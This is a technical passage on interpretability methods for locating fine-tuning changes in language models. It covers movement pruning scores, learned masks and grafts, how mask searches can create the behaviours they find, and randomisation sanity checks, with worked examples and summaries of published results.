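where α is the learning rate for the scores. If w is positive and its gradient is negative, gradient descent pushes w up, away from zero, and the score rises. It also rises when w is negative and training pushes it further down. A push towards zero lowers the score. Switched-off weights keep receiving score updates, so a weight can return to the network later.

Movement pruning worked well as a compression method when very few weights were kept. With 3% of its weights left, BERT scored 76.3 on a question-answering benchmark, compared with 54.5 when the largest weights were kept and 88.1 for the full model. Keeping the largest weights worked better when more than about 70% of them remained.

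### What the movement score measures

The name suggests a record of how far each weight moved during fine-tuning. A short calculation shows that it is something different. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η and no masking, each step changes a weight by

Δw = −η × ∂L/∂w

so −w × ∂L/∂w equals w × Δw/η. The square of the weight changes in the same step by

(w + Δw)² − w² = 2w × Δw + (Δw)²

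Solving for w × Δw and adding up all the steps gives an exact result:

S = (α/2η) × [w_final² − w_initial² − Σ(Δw)²]

When the steps are small, the last sum is usually negligible, and the score is proportional to half the change in the squared weight, so it measures growth away from zero. The pretrained value matters only through its square, so a weight that goes from −0.5 to +0.5 scores about zero, although it has moved a full unit and reversed its effect. The score also depends on the weight's starting size, so a weight that grows from 2.00 to 2.01 scores about the same as one that grows from 0 to 0.20, which is twenty times as far.

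Several ordinary features of training break the approximation. One is large steps, because if a weight jumps from 0 to 0.20 in a single step, the sum contains only 0 × Δw and the score is zero. If the weight covers the same distance in a hundred equal steps, the score is within 1% of its expected value. Noise also breaks the approximation, because every step back and forth adds to Σ(Δw)² even when the weight's net change is zero. After 10,000 steps of 0.001 each, that term is 0.01, a quarter of the 0.04 increase in the squared weight when the weight goes from 0 to 0.20.

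The Adam optimizer is a more serious problem, because the size of its steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient. Two weights could both move steadily from 1.0 to 1.1 while one had gradients ten times larger than the other. Their squares would change by the same amount, but their movement scores would differ by a factor of ten. A falling learning rate also distorts the sum, because late gradients count for more relative to the distance they move the weight. Weight decay adds another distortion, because it shrinks weights separately from the loss gradient.

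A high movement score doesn't by itself show that a weight moved. When masking switches a weight off, the weight gets no gradient of its own and stays where it is, but its score continues to change. In *Pruning Pre-trained Language Models Without Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2022) froze every weight of BERT and trained only the scores. With 3% of the weights left, their best version reached 80.9% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, against 76.1% for movement pruning. Their scores are the same type as movement scores and rank weights usefully, even though the surviving weights all keep their exact pretrained values.

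### The same weights under different scores

The table uses three invented weights to show how far the rankings can diverge. The movement column uses the small-step approximation, and the last column is the product of the final gradient and the weight difference, without its sign.

| Weight | Before | After | Final gradient | SNIP | Movement | Absolute change | Gradient × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
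| A | 2.00 | 2.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.010 |

SNIP ranks A first by a wide margin. By movement, A and C are practically tied and B is far behind. By absolute change, B and C tie and A is last. Multiplying the gradient by the change puts C first and A last. The arithmetic in every column is correct, and a researcher could use any of them to build a plausible account of where the skill is.

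SNIP, Wanda and zero ablation can indicate which parts the fine-tuned model uses, but they can't separate what fine-tuning added from what was there before, because they are computed from the fine-tuned model alone. A is the clearest example, since its SNIP score would still be 0.20 if fine-tuning had left it at exactly 2.00. Much of what a fine-tuned model uses may be old, as with Prakash and colleagues' box-tracking heads. Movement scores, in contrast, can miss a change that fine-tuning did make. B ranks last by movement score, even though fine-tuning weakened that connection by 40%, which might be how the model lost an unwanted habit.

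### Scores that compare the two models

Each method has a variant that uses the pretrained weights. The ablation variant reverts a part to its pretrained weights, rather than zeroing it, and measures how the loss changes. Like any ablation, this needs one run per part. The SNIP variant multiplies the gradient by the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, which estimates the effect of every such reversion after one backward pass. The integrated gradients variant uses the pretrained weights as the baseline.

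These variants address the right question, but redundancy affects them as well. The toy model gives the following scores, using the output y in place of the loss and ignoring signs:

| Score | p | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, one weight at a time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × weight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverting one weight at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × change, gradient from the fine-tuned model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
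| Gradient × change, gradient from the pretrained model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from the pretrained model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four comparisons with the pretrained model correctly score p at zero. Two of them also score u and v at zero, because after fine-tuning either weight can make up for the other. Taking the gradient at the pretrained model detects both, but their scores add up to twice the change that occurred. Integrated gradients gets the total right and splits it evenly, but the even split hides that either weight would have been enough. Gong and colleagues' remedy also works here. With v already reverted, the effect of reverting u rises from 0 to 1.

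Applying some of the changes alone, and then only the rest, gives firmer evidence of which changes matter than any single ranking. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) provides an example, though from repairing a damaged model rather than fine-tuning. A language model examined a damaged copy of itself, named one matrix as the cause, and proposed changes to that matrix and 19 others. On 200 held-out problems, changing only the named matrix brought accuracy close to that of the undamaged model, while changing only the other 19 left the copy broken. The change to the named matrix was therefore both sufficient and necessary for the repair.

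## How does a learned mask find a region, and can it create what it finds?

Scores computed for one part at a time are unreliable when several parts can do the same job. Learning a mask avoids this problem by searching for a set of parts that works together. The search uses gradient descent, which is also how models learn, so when a mask succeeds, the behaviour may already have been in the selected region, or the search may have created it there.

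### Learning a mask step by step

Mask learning keeps all the model's weights frozen. Each part under study, whether a weight, a neuron or a head, gets one adjustable number s, and the sigmoid function turns that number into a mask value between 0 and 1:

m = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

The model then runs with each part multiplied by its mask value. At every training step, gradient descent adjusts these numbers, and nothing else, to reduce

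task loss + λ × (sum of the mask values)

After the mask is trained, a threshold such as 0.5 converts each of its values to 0 or 1, and the parts of the model with a 1 form the region.

The constant λ sets the penalty for keeping each part, so a higher λ gives a smaller region. A finding that a skill takes up 0.1% of a model therefore depends partly on the choice of λ and on how much performance the researchers were willing to lose.

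Mask learning is closely related to the gradient scores. For a mask on a single weight w, the loss changes with the mask value at the rate w × ∂L/∂w, which is the SNIP score before the absolute value. SNIP calculates this rate once, with the whole model switched on, while mask learning recalculates it at every step, with other parts already partly off. In the toy model y = p × min(1, u + v), u appears useless while v is fully on, but starts to matter once the penalty has turned both down far enough.

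Fractional mask values can cause errors when the mask is thresholded. Suppose any one of three interchangeable weights could produce the behaviour alone. The penalty is the same for setting all three masks to 1/3 as for keeping one weight and dropping two, so the search may well settle on 1/3 for each. Thresholding then deletes all three weights, and the behaviour disappears.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, deal with this by making the sigmoid steeper during training until it is almost an on-off switch. Replacing the final soft mask with ones and zeros changed accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use an on-off switch from the start and substitute a smooth slope only when calculating gradients, much like the straight-through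 trick in movement pruning.

Another solution is the hard concrete distribution, which *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) introduced. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) used it to look for language skills in the weights, neurons or layers of pretrained models. The mask value is now random, and the adjustable number, a, shifts the odds. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) sets out the calculation, which repeats at every training step:

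1. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1.
2. Compute q = sigmoid((log(r/(1 − r)) + a)/β), where β is a fixed constant.
3. Stretch and clip the result: m = min(1, max(0, 1.2q − 0.1)).

Any q below 1/12 gives a mask value of exactly 0, and any q above 11/12 gives exactly 1. When β is 2/3 and a is 0, the mask is exactly 0 in 17% of draws and exactly 1 in 17%. Raising a to 3 changes these figures to 1% and 80%. The probability that the mask isn't zero is sigmoid(a + β × log 11), which changes smoothly with a, so the penalty can use it directly. The penalty is now the same for a part that is a third on as for one that is fully on, and the continual noise keeps the search from relying on one exact combination of fractions.

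These techniques make the final mask cleaner, but they don't affect whether the search finds a behaviour or creates it. Hard concrete isn't always the better choice. Gao and colleagues tried it for pruning and couldn't get it to outperform their own method.

### Switching off or reverting

How a mask treats the parts it excludes matters more than the choice of relaxation. A mask on a fine-tuned model can set those parts to zero or, as in grafting, return them to their pretrained values. A mask that excludes everything therefore leaves either a network whose weights are all zero or the pretrained model. In the toy model, the smallest zeroing mask that works must keep p and either u or v, while the smallest graft needs only u or v because the pretrained model already has p.

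Only grafting isolates what fine-tuning added. In a graft, a weight that fine-tuning didn't change has the same value whether or not the mask includes it, so including it can't lower the loss, and the penalty removes it from the region. A zeroing mask has to keep everything the task requires, including the model's general knowledge of the language. This explains why the small regions that Panigrahi and colleagues found worked as grafts but failed when the other weights were set to zero.

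Grafting still leaves many models to search over. If fine-tuning changed n weights, there are 2ⁿ possible graft masks, each giving a different mixture of old and new values. Nearly all of these mixtures are models that never existed during training.

Some methods also train the mask to find a region that is necessary. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes DiscoGP, which learns masks for weights and for the connections between components. One term in its loss pushes the network outside the region towards random answers. This guards against choosing a region that is sufficient but has a spare copy elsewhere. However, if the rest of the network then fails, that is weak evidence for the region, because the masks were trained to produce that failure.

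### The RoBERTa grafts

The best-known use of a graft mask is still the 2023 work by Panigrahi and colleagues. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 13 tasks, including judging sentiment, sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most experiments used 4,096 training examples per class, and some used 64.

The search began with a small mask of the weights that had moved most. Each entry in the mask had an adjustable number that controlled whether to flip it, which would add that weight to the region or remove it. At the start, almost nothing flipped. The search had no explicit penalty on the region's size, and the region stayed small because the search took only 100 steps. The learning rate was ten million because the gradient for each number includes two very small factors, the weight difference and the slope of the sigmoid, which is nearly flat at the starting point.

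The learned regions contained at most 0.01% of the weights. For four of the tasks, the paper also reports grafts of the same size chosen at random, and grafts of the weights to which the pretrained model's answers were most sensitive:

| Task | Fully fine-tuned | Learned graft | Most sensitive weights | Random graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| News topic | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
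| Does this sentence answer the question? | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| Are these questions duplicates? | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

The scores are percentages, and the last row uses F1, which combines precision and recall. The advantage of learned grafts over the weights that moved most was smaller for larger regions.

With 4,096 examples per class, the learned grafts recovered more than 95% of fine-tuned accuracy on every task. With 64, three tasks fell slightly short, at 93% or 94%. These percentages slightly overstate the recovery because they include accuracy that the model had before fine-tuning. If we use the random graft as a stand-in for the pretrained model, the learned grafts in the table recovered 88% to 100% of the improvement. That is still impressive for so few weights, and random grafts performed poorly even when they were a hundred times larger.

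But a grafted model does not behave exactly like the fine-tuned one. The two gave the same answer on 86% to 97% of test examples, depending on the task. The grafts were also much less overconfident. On the question-and-sentence task, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.0 percentage points for the graft and 10.2 for the fine-tuned model. When Panigrahi and colleagues tested these models on a different task, deciding whether one statement contradicts another, the graft scored 80.1% and the fully fine-tuned model 62.1%.

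Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that the graft captures the skill without the quirks of the training set. Alternatively, the mask search itself may have improved the model. Either way, the changes to the other 99.99% of the weights had real effects, including the overconfidence and the poor transfer. The search only had to preserve accuracy on the task, and the region was sufficient for that.

They also trained one model on eight datasets together and learned a separate region for each. The regions overlapped little, and grafting one helped mainly with its own task and closely related ones. Combining the regions for several tasks recovered around 70% of the improvement on those tasks. These results are some evidence that the tasks have separate locations. The combinations are the stronger evidence, because nobody had trained the regions to work together. The low overlap is harder to interpret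 because it depends partly on how the search started. Overlap rose when the searches began from a larger shared mask.

### The optimizer decides whether a skill is localized

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. They repeated the experiment on two tasks with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The fine-tuned models performed well, but small grafts no longer did. Small grafts performed well again when fine-tuning included a penalty on the total distance the weights moved, Σ|θ_ft − θ_pre|.

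A likely reason is that Adam spreads a change more evenly. Suppose ten weights have a gradient of 100 and 10,000 weights have a gradient of 1. For a small step, a weight's effect on the loss is its gradient times the distance it moves. Under SGD, that distance is proportional to the gradient, so the ten weights contribute 10 × 100² = 100,000 and the others 10,000 × 1² = 10,000. The ten weights therefore account for 91% of the improvement. Under Adam, all the weights move roughly the same distance, so the contributions are 1,000 and 10,000, and the ten weights account for only 9%. A penalty on distance counters this spreading by holding a weight in place unless moving it lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

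A search can miss a small region that exists, and the way this one started may also have contributed to the failure. It began with the weights that had moved most, but after training with Adam, how far a weight moved is a poor guide to whether it matters. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained a model on several tasks together, small grafts worked even with AdamW and no penalty. They speculate that learning many tasks at once encourages a model to keep them separate. But their standard procedure for these models also started the search from an empty mask, so the different search may partly explain why small grafts worked.

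Either way, the same pretrained model can learn the same skill about equally well and end up with or without a small graft, so how localized a skill is depends partly on how the model was trained. Adding the distance penalty during fine-tuning could make a new behaviour easier to find. But anyone studying a released model has to accept the optimizer it was trained with, which for a large language model is more likely to be a relative of Adam than plain SGD.

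### Learning a mask is a kind of training

The main objection to learned masks is that choosing what to remove can give a network a behaviour it didn't have before. Suppose ten parts each push towards an answer with a strength of 1, and ten others push against it just as strongly. In the full model, these pushes cancel out. A mask that switches off the ten opposing parts leaves a net push of 10 towards the answer, even though all it did was set parts to zero.

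A learned mask can produce a skill in a network that has never been trained and so has no skill to locate. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) took small image-recognition networks with random weights, froze the weights and trained only a mask. Without the mask, a network identified handwritten digits correctly about 10% of the time, which is chance. With it, accuracy rose to 95.3%. Accuracy reached 98.0%, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training, when they also gave the random weights in each layer the same size, kept their signs and rescaled them to make up for the deleted ones. On a harder test with small photographs, the best mask reached 76.5% and ordinary training 78.3%.

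The effect also appears in larger networks. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave each random weight a score and kept the top 30% in every layer. They updated the scores with the same kind of straight-through gradient that movement pruning uses. One random network had 69 million weights, and with only the selected 20.6 million it classified 73.3% of images correctly on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A smaller network with 21.8 million fully trained weights had the same accuracy.

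Their explanation is that there are so many subnetworks that some are bound to perform well. If each has a tiny probability q of performing well, the chance that all S fail is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. A network with only 1,000 weights has about 10²⁹⁹ subnetworks that keep exactly half of them. The number of possible subnetworks is largest when a mask keeps around half the weights, and masks that kept 30% to 70% worked best, as this explanation predicts.

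Masks can also create a working language model from random weights. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied different masks to a single layer of random weights to make the layers of a translation model. With pretrained word representations, the model reached 98% of a trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark and 92% on another. Because masks can do this, *Break It Down* (2023) repeats its mask experiments on randomly initialized models as a control.

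The RoBERTa grafts keep only one weight in 10,000, while these masks keep a large share of the network. The small size limits what the search can do, but even a mask this small could in principle store the answer to every training example. Specifying which 8,500 of 85 million weights to graft takes about 125,000 bits, while the correct answers to 8,192 yes-or-no training examples take only 8,192 bits. Good results on new test examples rule out pure memorization but not learning, because ordinary training also generalizes. The short search is a better argument for localization in RoBERTa than the small mask, because 100 steps left little time for learning.

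### Adding skills by deleting weights

Lu and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a very sparse mask can create a skill in a language model. Their method, Deletion Tuning, starts from a model that hasn't yet had the training in question and learns which weights to set to zero. It deletes weights only from the gate projection, a matrix in each feed-forward block that controls how strongly each neuron passes on its signal. The weights it doesn't delete keep their original values. An earlier version of the paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation*, calls the method Bit-Mask Tuning.

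The masks deleted fewer than 0.05% of the models' weights. With reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, this gave the following accuracies:

| Model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Deletion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 1.2% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 53.5% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 40.2% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
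| Qwen, 30 billion | 49.4% | 58.4% | 58.5% |

The Llama and Qwen scores come from different tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Deletion scored lower than full fine-tuning in the smaller models but matched it in the larger ones. It also worked with supervised fine-tuning and for training models to use software tools.

The improvement came from learning the mask. Lu and colleagues used Wanda scores to choose the starting mask, but deleting weights by Wanda score alone left every model within 2.4 points of its original accuracy, even at the best of eight deletion rates. Some of the gains may come from simple changes such as using the expected answer format, especially for the smallest model, which began at 1.2%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 74.0% of them before training and 80.1% with the mask, and a change of format seems unlikely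 to explain all of that increase.

Lu and colleagues suggest that comparing which weights are deleted for different tasks could help locate what post-training changes, but their experiments give two reasons for caution. They allowed deletions only in the gate projections, while full fine-tuning can change every matrix. Training a random 0.05% of the weights in the 8-billion-weight Llama model also gave 83.1%, almost the same as deletion, so a very different set of weights could support the same improvement.

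The resulting models also differ in how far their answers drift from the original model's. Lu and colleagues measured this drift using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-weight model produced a drift of 1.5, while deletion never produced more than 0.05. Deletion also kept accuracy on earlier tasks within one point of the original. The two kinds of weight change are similar in some overall geometric properties, such as how many independent directions they use, but these properties can match even when the individual weights don't. A mask can therefore match a fine-tuned model's accuracy without reproducing what fine-tuning did.

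A zeroing mask can also improve a model that has already been fine-tuned. In *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) took fine-tuned Llama models and trained a mask to delete 10% of the weights in a block of four layers. In one 7-billion-weight model, accuracy at following precise instructions rose from 41.2% to 44.1%, and accuracy on a programming test rose from 29.4% to 31.8%. Random deletions and further ordinary fine-tuning each lowered both scores. If a region can outperform the complete model, its performance can't simply measure how much of the model's skill it contains.

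The experiment also shows how easily such a search could mislead someone about where a skill is located. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried several blocks of layers and chose the most promising one. For mathematics, this was layers 4 to 7 in one Llama model and layers 24 to 27 in another. Someone might conclude that mathematical skill is located in early layers in the first model and late layers in the second, when the search had only found good places to delete weights.

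### Thirty nodes for a nonsense task

Gao and colleagues tried to make the search easier by changing the model. They trained transformers on computer code with nearly all weights fixed at zero, leaving as few as about one in 1,000 non-zero. They then learned masks over nodes, which are individual neurons or channels for reading and writing information. The mask fixes each excluded node at its average activity. The remaining nodes and their connections form a circuit. These circuits carry out skills learned in pretraining, not fine-tuning, but the mask search works the same way.

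The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. One circuit, which closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, uses 12 nodes and 9 connections. Removing the circuits from the full model badly damaged its performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

A more demanding test used a circuit that counted nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that longer lists should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The unmasked model did make those mistakes, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers would have been unlikely to predict this from a circuit that the search had invented.

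A later replication on models trained on simple stories was less reassuring. The researcher confirmed that models with sparse weights usually have smaller circuits, and that these look easy to interpret. One task was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went out" with the right pronoun, "he" or "she". The researcher then replaced the correct answers with nonsense, using "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The mask search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

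The difference between 10 and 30 nodes shows that the search responded to what the model had learned. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and without the comparison it would have looked like a successful discovery. Nobody had trained the model to answer "is" after male names, so the search must have assembled that behaviour from parts with other uses.

Even for real tasks, some nodes changed their role once the rest of the model was removed, so an accurate explanation of their circuits would be false for the full model. In a circuit for predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, one node responded only to questions. In the full model, the same node's activity at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether it was a question. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over all the words, although in the full model it had focused on the name. The circuit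 still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names.

Another experiment tested whether the search finds the same mechanism each time. The model read sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and had to choose between "him" and "her" to refer to the first person. In every sentence used to learn the masks, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% in such cases, so it wasn't relying on the opposite of the second name's gender.

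The researcher ran the search 100 times with different random starting masks and orders of examples, and 77 runs met the required loss. Many of those circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero when both people in the sentence had the same gender. They had met the required loss by using a shortcut that the model itself didn't use. Adding same-gender sentences to the calibration data would prevent this error, but a researcher would have to think of the shortcut first.

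Variation between runs doesn't always mean the search has gone wrong. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) used DiscoGP on GPT-2 small with different random seeds and found multiple sparse circuits for the same tasks. Every circuit was at least 82% accurate and used at most 4.3% of the connections. This could happen because the model has real redundancy or because the search creates its own solutions. Testing the circuits on cases outside the calibration data can help distinguish these explanations, as the same-gender sentences did.

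### Making the search harder to fool

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful to the model, but they defend replacing excluded nodes with their average activity. This can put the model in a state that never occurs naturally, but they argue that it should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is probably true when the nodes to replace are chosen without regard to the result. Training a mask, however, involves searching many combinations of nodes for ones that help, so it can find the rare cases where the unnatural state improves performance. The check that removing the circuit damages the model is a better defence, though it doesn't show that the nodes play the same role in the circuit as in the model.

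The replication used zeros in place of averages because zeros gave smaller circuits. With averages, even the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes. The researcher later thought that using zeros was a mistake and that averages might have given more faithful circuits. If so, researchers who compare methods by circuit size will tend to choose the one that gives the less accurate explanation.

The rescaling of the running total, which explains part of the compensation after ablation, also lets the search find circuits that score well while supplying less of the useful signal than the full model does. Suppose the full model's total has a length of 10, of which 1 points towards the correct answer. If a circuit produces a total of length 1 with 0.3 pointing the right way, its useful signal is smaller, but after rescaling it is three times as strong as in the full model. The replication prevented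 this by freezing the rescaling factors at their values in the full model. The circuits then became much larger. They handled same-gender sentences better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. Freezing the factors removes one source of error, but it doesn't make the result trustworthy.

A more general proposal is for the search to remove only some of the excluded parts at each step, chosen either at random or by an adversary trying to make the circuit fail. In the earlier example with ten parts for an answer and ten against, a mask can create a preference only if all or most of the opposing parts are off. Random removals would often leave several of them on, which would weaken or eliminate the preference. An adversary is a tougher test, but if it can choose a different removal for every example, it can exploit random noise and break a circuit that the model really uses.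 The proposal therefore has it choose one removal for a whole batch.

Researchers could apply this to fine-tuning by varying the weights outside a graft, which all stay at their pretrained values while the graft mask is trained. If the region holds the new skill, the model should usually keep that skill when a random half of the other weights are set to their fine-tuned values. If the model loses the skill, the graft works only when the other weights have their pretrained values, rather than the values they have in the fine-tuned model.

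## Do the scores pass randomisation checks?

A mask search can create the behaviour it finds, so a region that produces the behaviour is not enough to show that the behaviour was already located there. In a randomisation check, researchers scramble or remove whatever the score is supposed to detect, compute the score again, and see whether they would still reach the same conclusion.

### The original checks on image explanations

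The checks come from research on saliency maps, which mark the pixels of an image that most affect a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several ways of making these maps. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back until all the weights were random. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network had memorized its training set and did no better than chance on new images. A map of what a network has learned should change in both tests.

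Plain gradient maps changed when layers were randomised. Guided BackProp, a popular variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without training. They had seemed convincing because they traced the bird in the photograph, but the outline came from the photograph, not the network.

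Integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient both gave mixed results. As the weights were randomised, the signed scores soon lost their correlation with the originals, but their absolute values still ranked the pixels in a similar order. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, which hadn't changed and dominated the product.

SNIP scores have the same form, with a weight in place of the pixel. Suppose the weights in a layer vary in size by a factor of 100 and their gradients by only a factor of 3. Scrambling the labels of the calibration data changes the gradients but not the weights, so the ranking stays much the same. Wanda doesn't use the loss, so scrambling the labels can't affect its scores unless the labels are part of the text the model reads.

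Passing a randomisation check shows only that a score depends on whatever was randomised. Ranking weights by size automatically passes the random-weights test, because new weights have new sizes, but this isn't evidence that large weights matter. Checking whether the scores changed is therefore too weak a test for localisation. A better test is whether the randomised model also yields a small region that appears to work.

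Failing a check can be misleading too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. When pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided BackProp highlighted the correct object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. With a single object, a correct map and a mere outline can look much the same.

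### Shuffling a pruning mask

In 2020, two groups ran similar checks on pruning. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, pruned untrained image networks using SNIP and three other scores, then trained the remaining weights. They repeated this with each mask shuffled within its layer, which kept the number of weights removed from each layer the same but picked them at random. The networks with shuffled masks performed as well or better. The scores were therefore useful for deciding how many weights to prune from each layer, but using them to choose individual weights gave no further benefit.

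Even the share of weights kept in each layer can have an uninteresting cause. One of the scores was the size of each weight. In an untrained network, the method used to draw the random starting weights determines their typical size in each layer. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread of starting weights, pruning by size became no better than random pruning. Another score, GraSP, is meant to keep the weights that most help training, but keeping the weights it ranked lowest gave the same accuracy.

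A similar problem affects measures that are supposed to show, from a network's weights alone, how well it has been trained. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) argues that trained models get good values on these measures partly because of how people choose starting weights, and finds that the measures don't distinguish critical layers from robust ones.

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) computed masks from images with shuffled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real images. These networks were as accurate as those with masks from real data. They also pruned networks without scores, using a simple formula to keep fewer weights in deeper layers and choosing those weights at random. With 90% of its weights deleted this way, a 32-layer network classified 93.0% of small photographs correctly, compared with 92.8% for both SNIP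 and GraSP.

These failures are largely specific to untrained networks. When Frankle and colleagues trained the networks for a while before pruning, SNIP gave better results and shuffling its masks began to reduce accuracy. Su and colleagues also found a method that passed, which prunes a trained network by weight size, keeps the trained values of the remaining weights and trains further. With 95% of the weights deleted, the 32-layer network reached 93.0% accuracy, compared with 91.3% when they shuffled the remaining values within each layer. Localization research usually scores trained models, so these results are more relevant to it than the failures in untrained networks.

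Learned masks have also passed randomisation checks. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) used a concrete relaxation, which is the hard concrete method without the stretching and clipping. Arora and Teuscher trained image networks briefly, froze the weights, learned a mask and then resumed training. The masks did better than their shuffled and inverted versions, especially when few weights remained. The same was true when the search ran on untrained weights.

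One network, pruned to 1.4% of its weights, reached 80.3% accuracy with a learned mask and 67.7% with SNIP. Arora and Teuscher attribute much of the difference to interactions between weights, which SNIP doesn't account for. But the learned mask also benefited from the brief initial training, while SNIP used the untrained network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interactions.

All of these researchers trained their networks after pruning them, which limits how far the results apply to a fixed fine-tuned model. Further training can repair the damage from a bad mask, so a shuffled mask may perform well even if it deleted weights that mattered before that training. Without retraining, a shuffled mask that sets many weights to zero will often break the model, so almost any sensible score will outperform it. Grafting allows a fairer comparison, because even a badly chosen graft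 leaves a working model.

### Language models with scrambled weights

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran a check on three of the four families of scores in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compared a learned mask, a gradient score for attention heads, and their own method, ACDC, a form of repeated ablation. ACDC works backwards from the output, removing one connection at a time and leaving it out if the output barely changes.

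The test model was a small two-layer transformer that had to continue repeated text, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The researchers permuted the weights within each layer, which destroyed this skill but kept the typical size of the activations about the same. Then they used each method to search for a circuit in the scrambled network that reproduced the original network's answers.

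All three methods came much closer to those answers in the intact network, so their results depend on what a model has learned. But the gradient score and the learned mask also made progress in the scrambled network when they replaced excluded parts with zeros. The learned mask made some progress even when the replacements came from other text. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. This result may not hold for fine-tuned models of normal size, because the model tested was tiny and learned the skill in pretraining.

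A different method, distributed alignment search, had a more encouraging result when checked on a fine-tuned language model. It uses gradient descent to find a group of directions in a layer's activity that carries a particular piece of information, then tests them by copying their values from one input to another and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* applied the method to a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The best of three searches predicted 95% of the changed answers in the fine-tuned model, compared with at most 39% in a random one.

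The random model is a weak control here because its later layers can't turn any information into a correct answer, so the search would fail even if the information were present. The post also scrambled the predicted answers while leaving the fine-tuned model intact, and accuracy on new examples fell to 51%, about chance. That drop was inevitable, because nobody can predict random labels. The search also couldn't fit the scrambled answers during training, where its loss stayed almost nine times as high. This is more useful evidence because it shows that the search can't fit arbitrary answers, though it could still fit a wrong but consistent rule, such as the nonsense pronoun task that a mask search solved with 30 nodes.

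Random networks can easily produce good-looking results in other interpretability research too. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's activity into many features, each active on only a few words. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised copies of those models. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature, and the researchers scored how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models.

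The features themselves differed in later layers, where those in the trained models became less tied to single words while those in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. An explanation such as "active on the word *bank*" can be accurate without describing anything the network learned. The type of randomisation also mattered. Copies with random weights that matched the average and spread of the trained weights resembled the trained models more closely than copies with the models' original starting weights did, so using only the starting weights would have given a weaker control.

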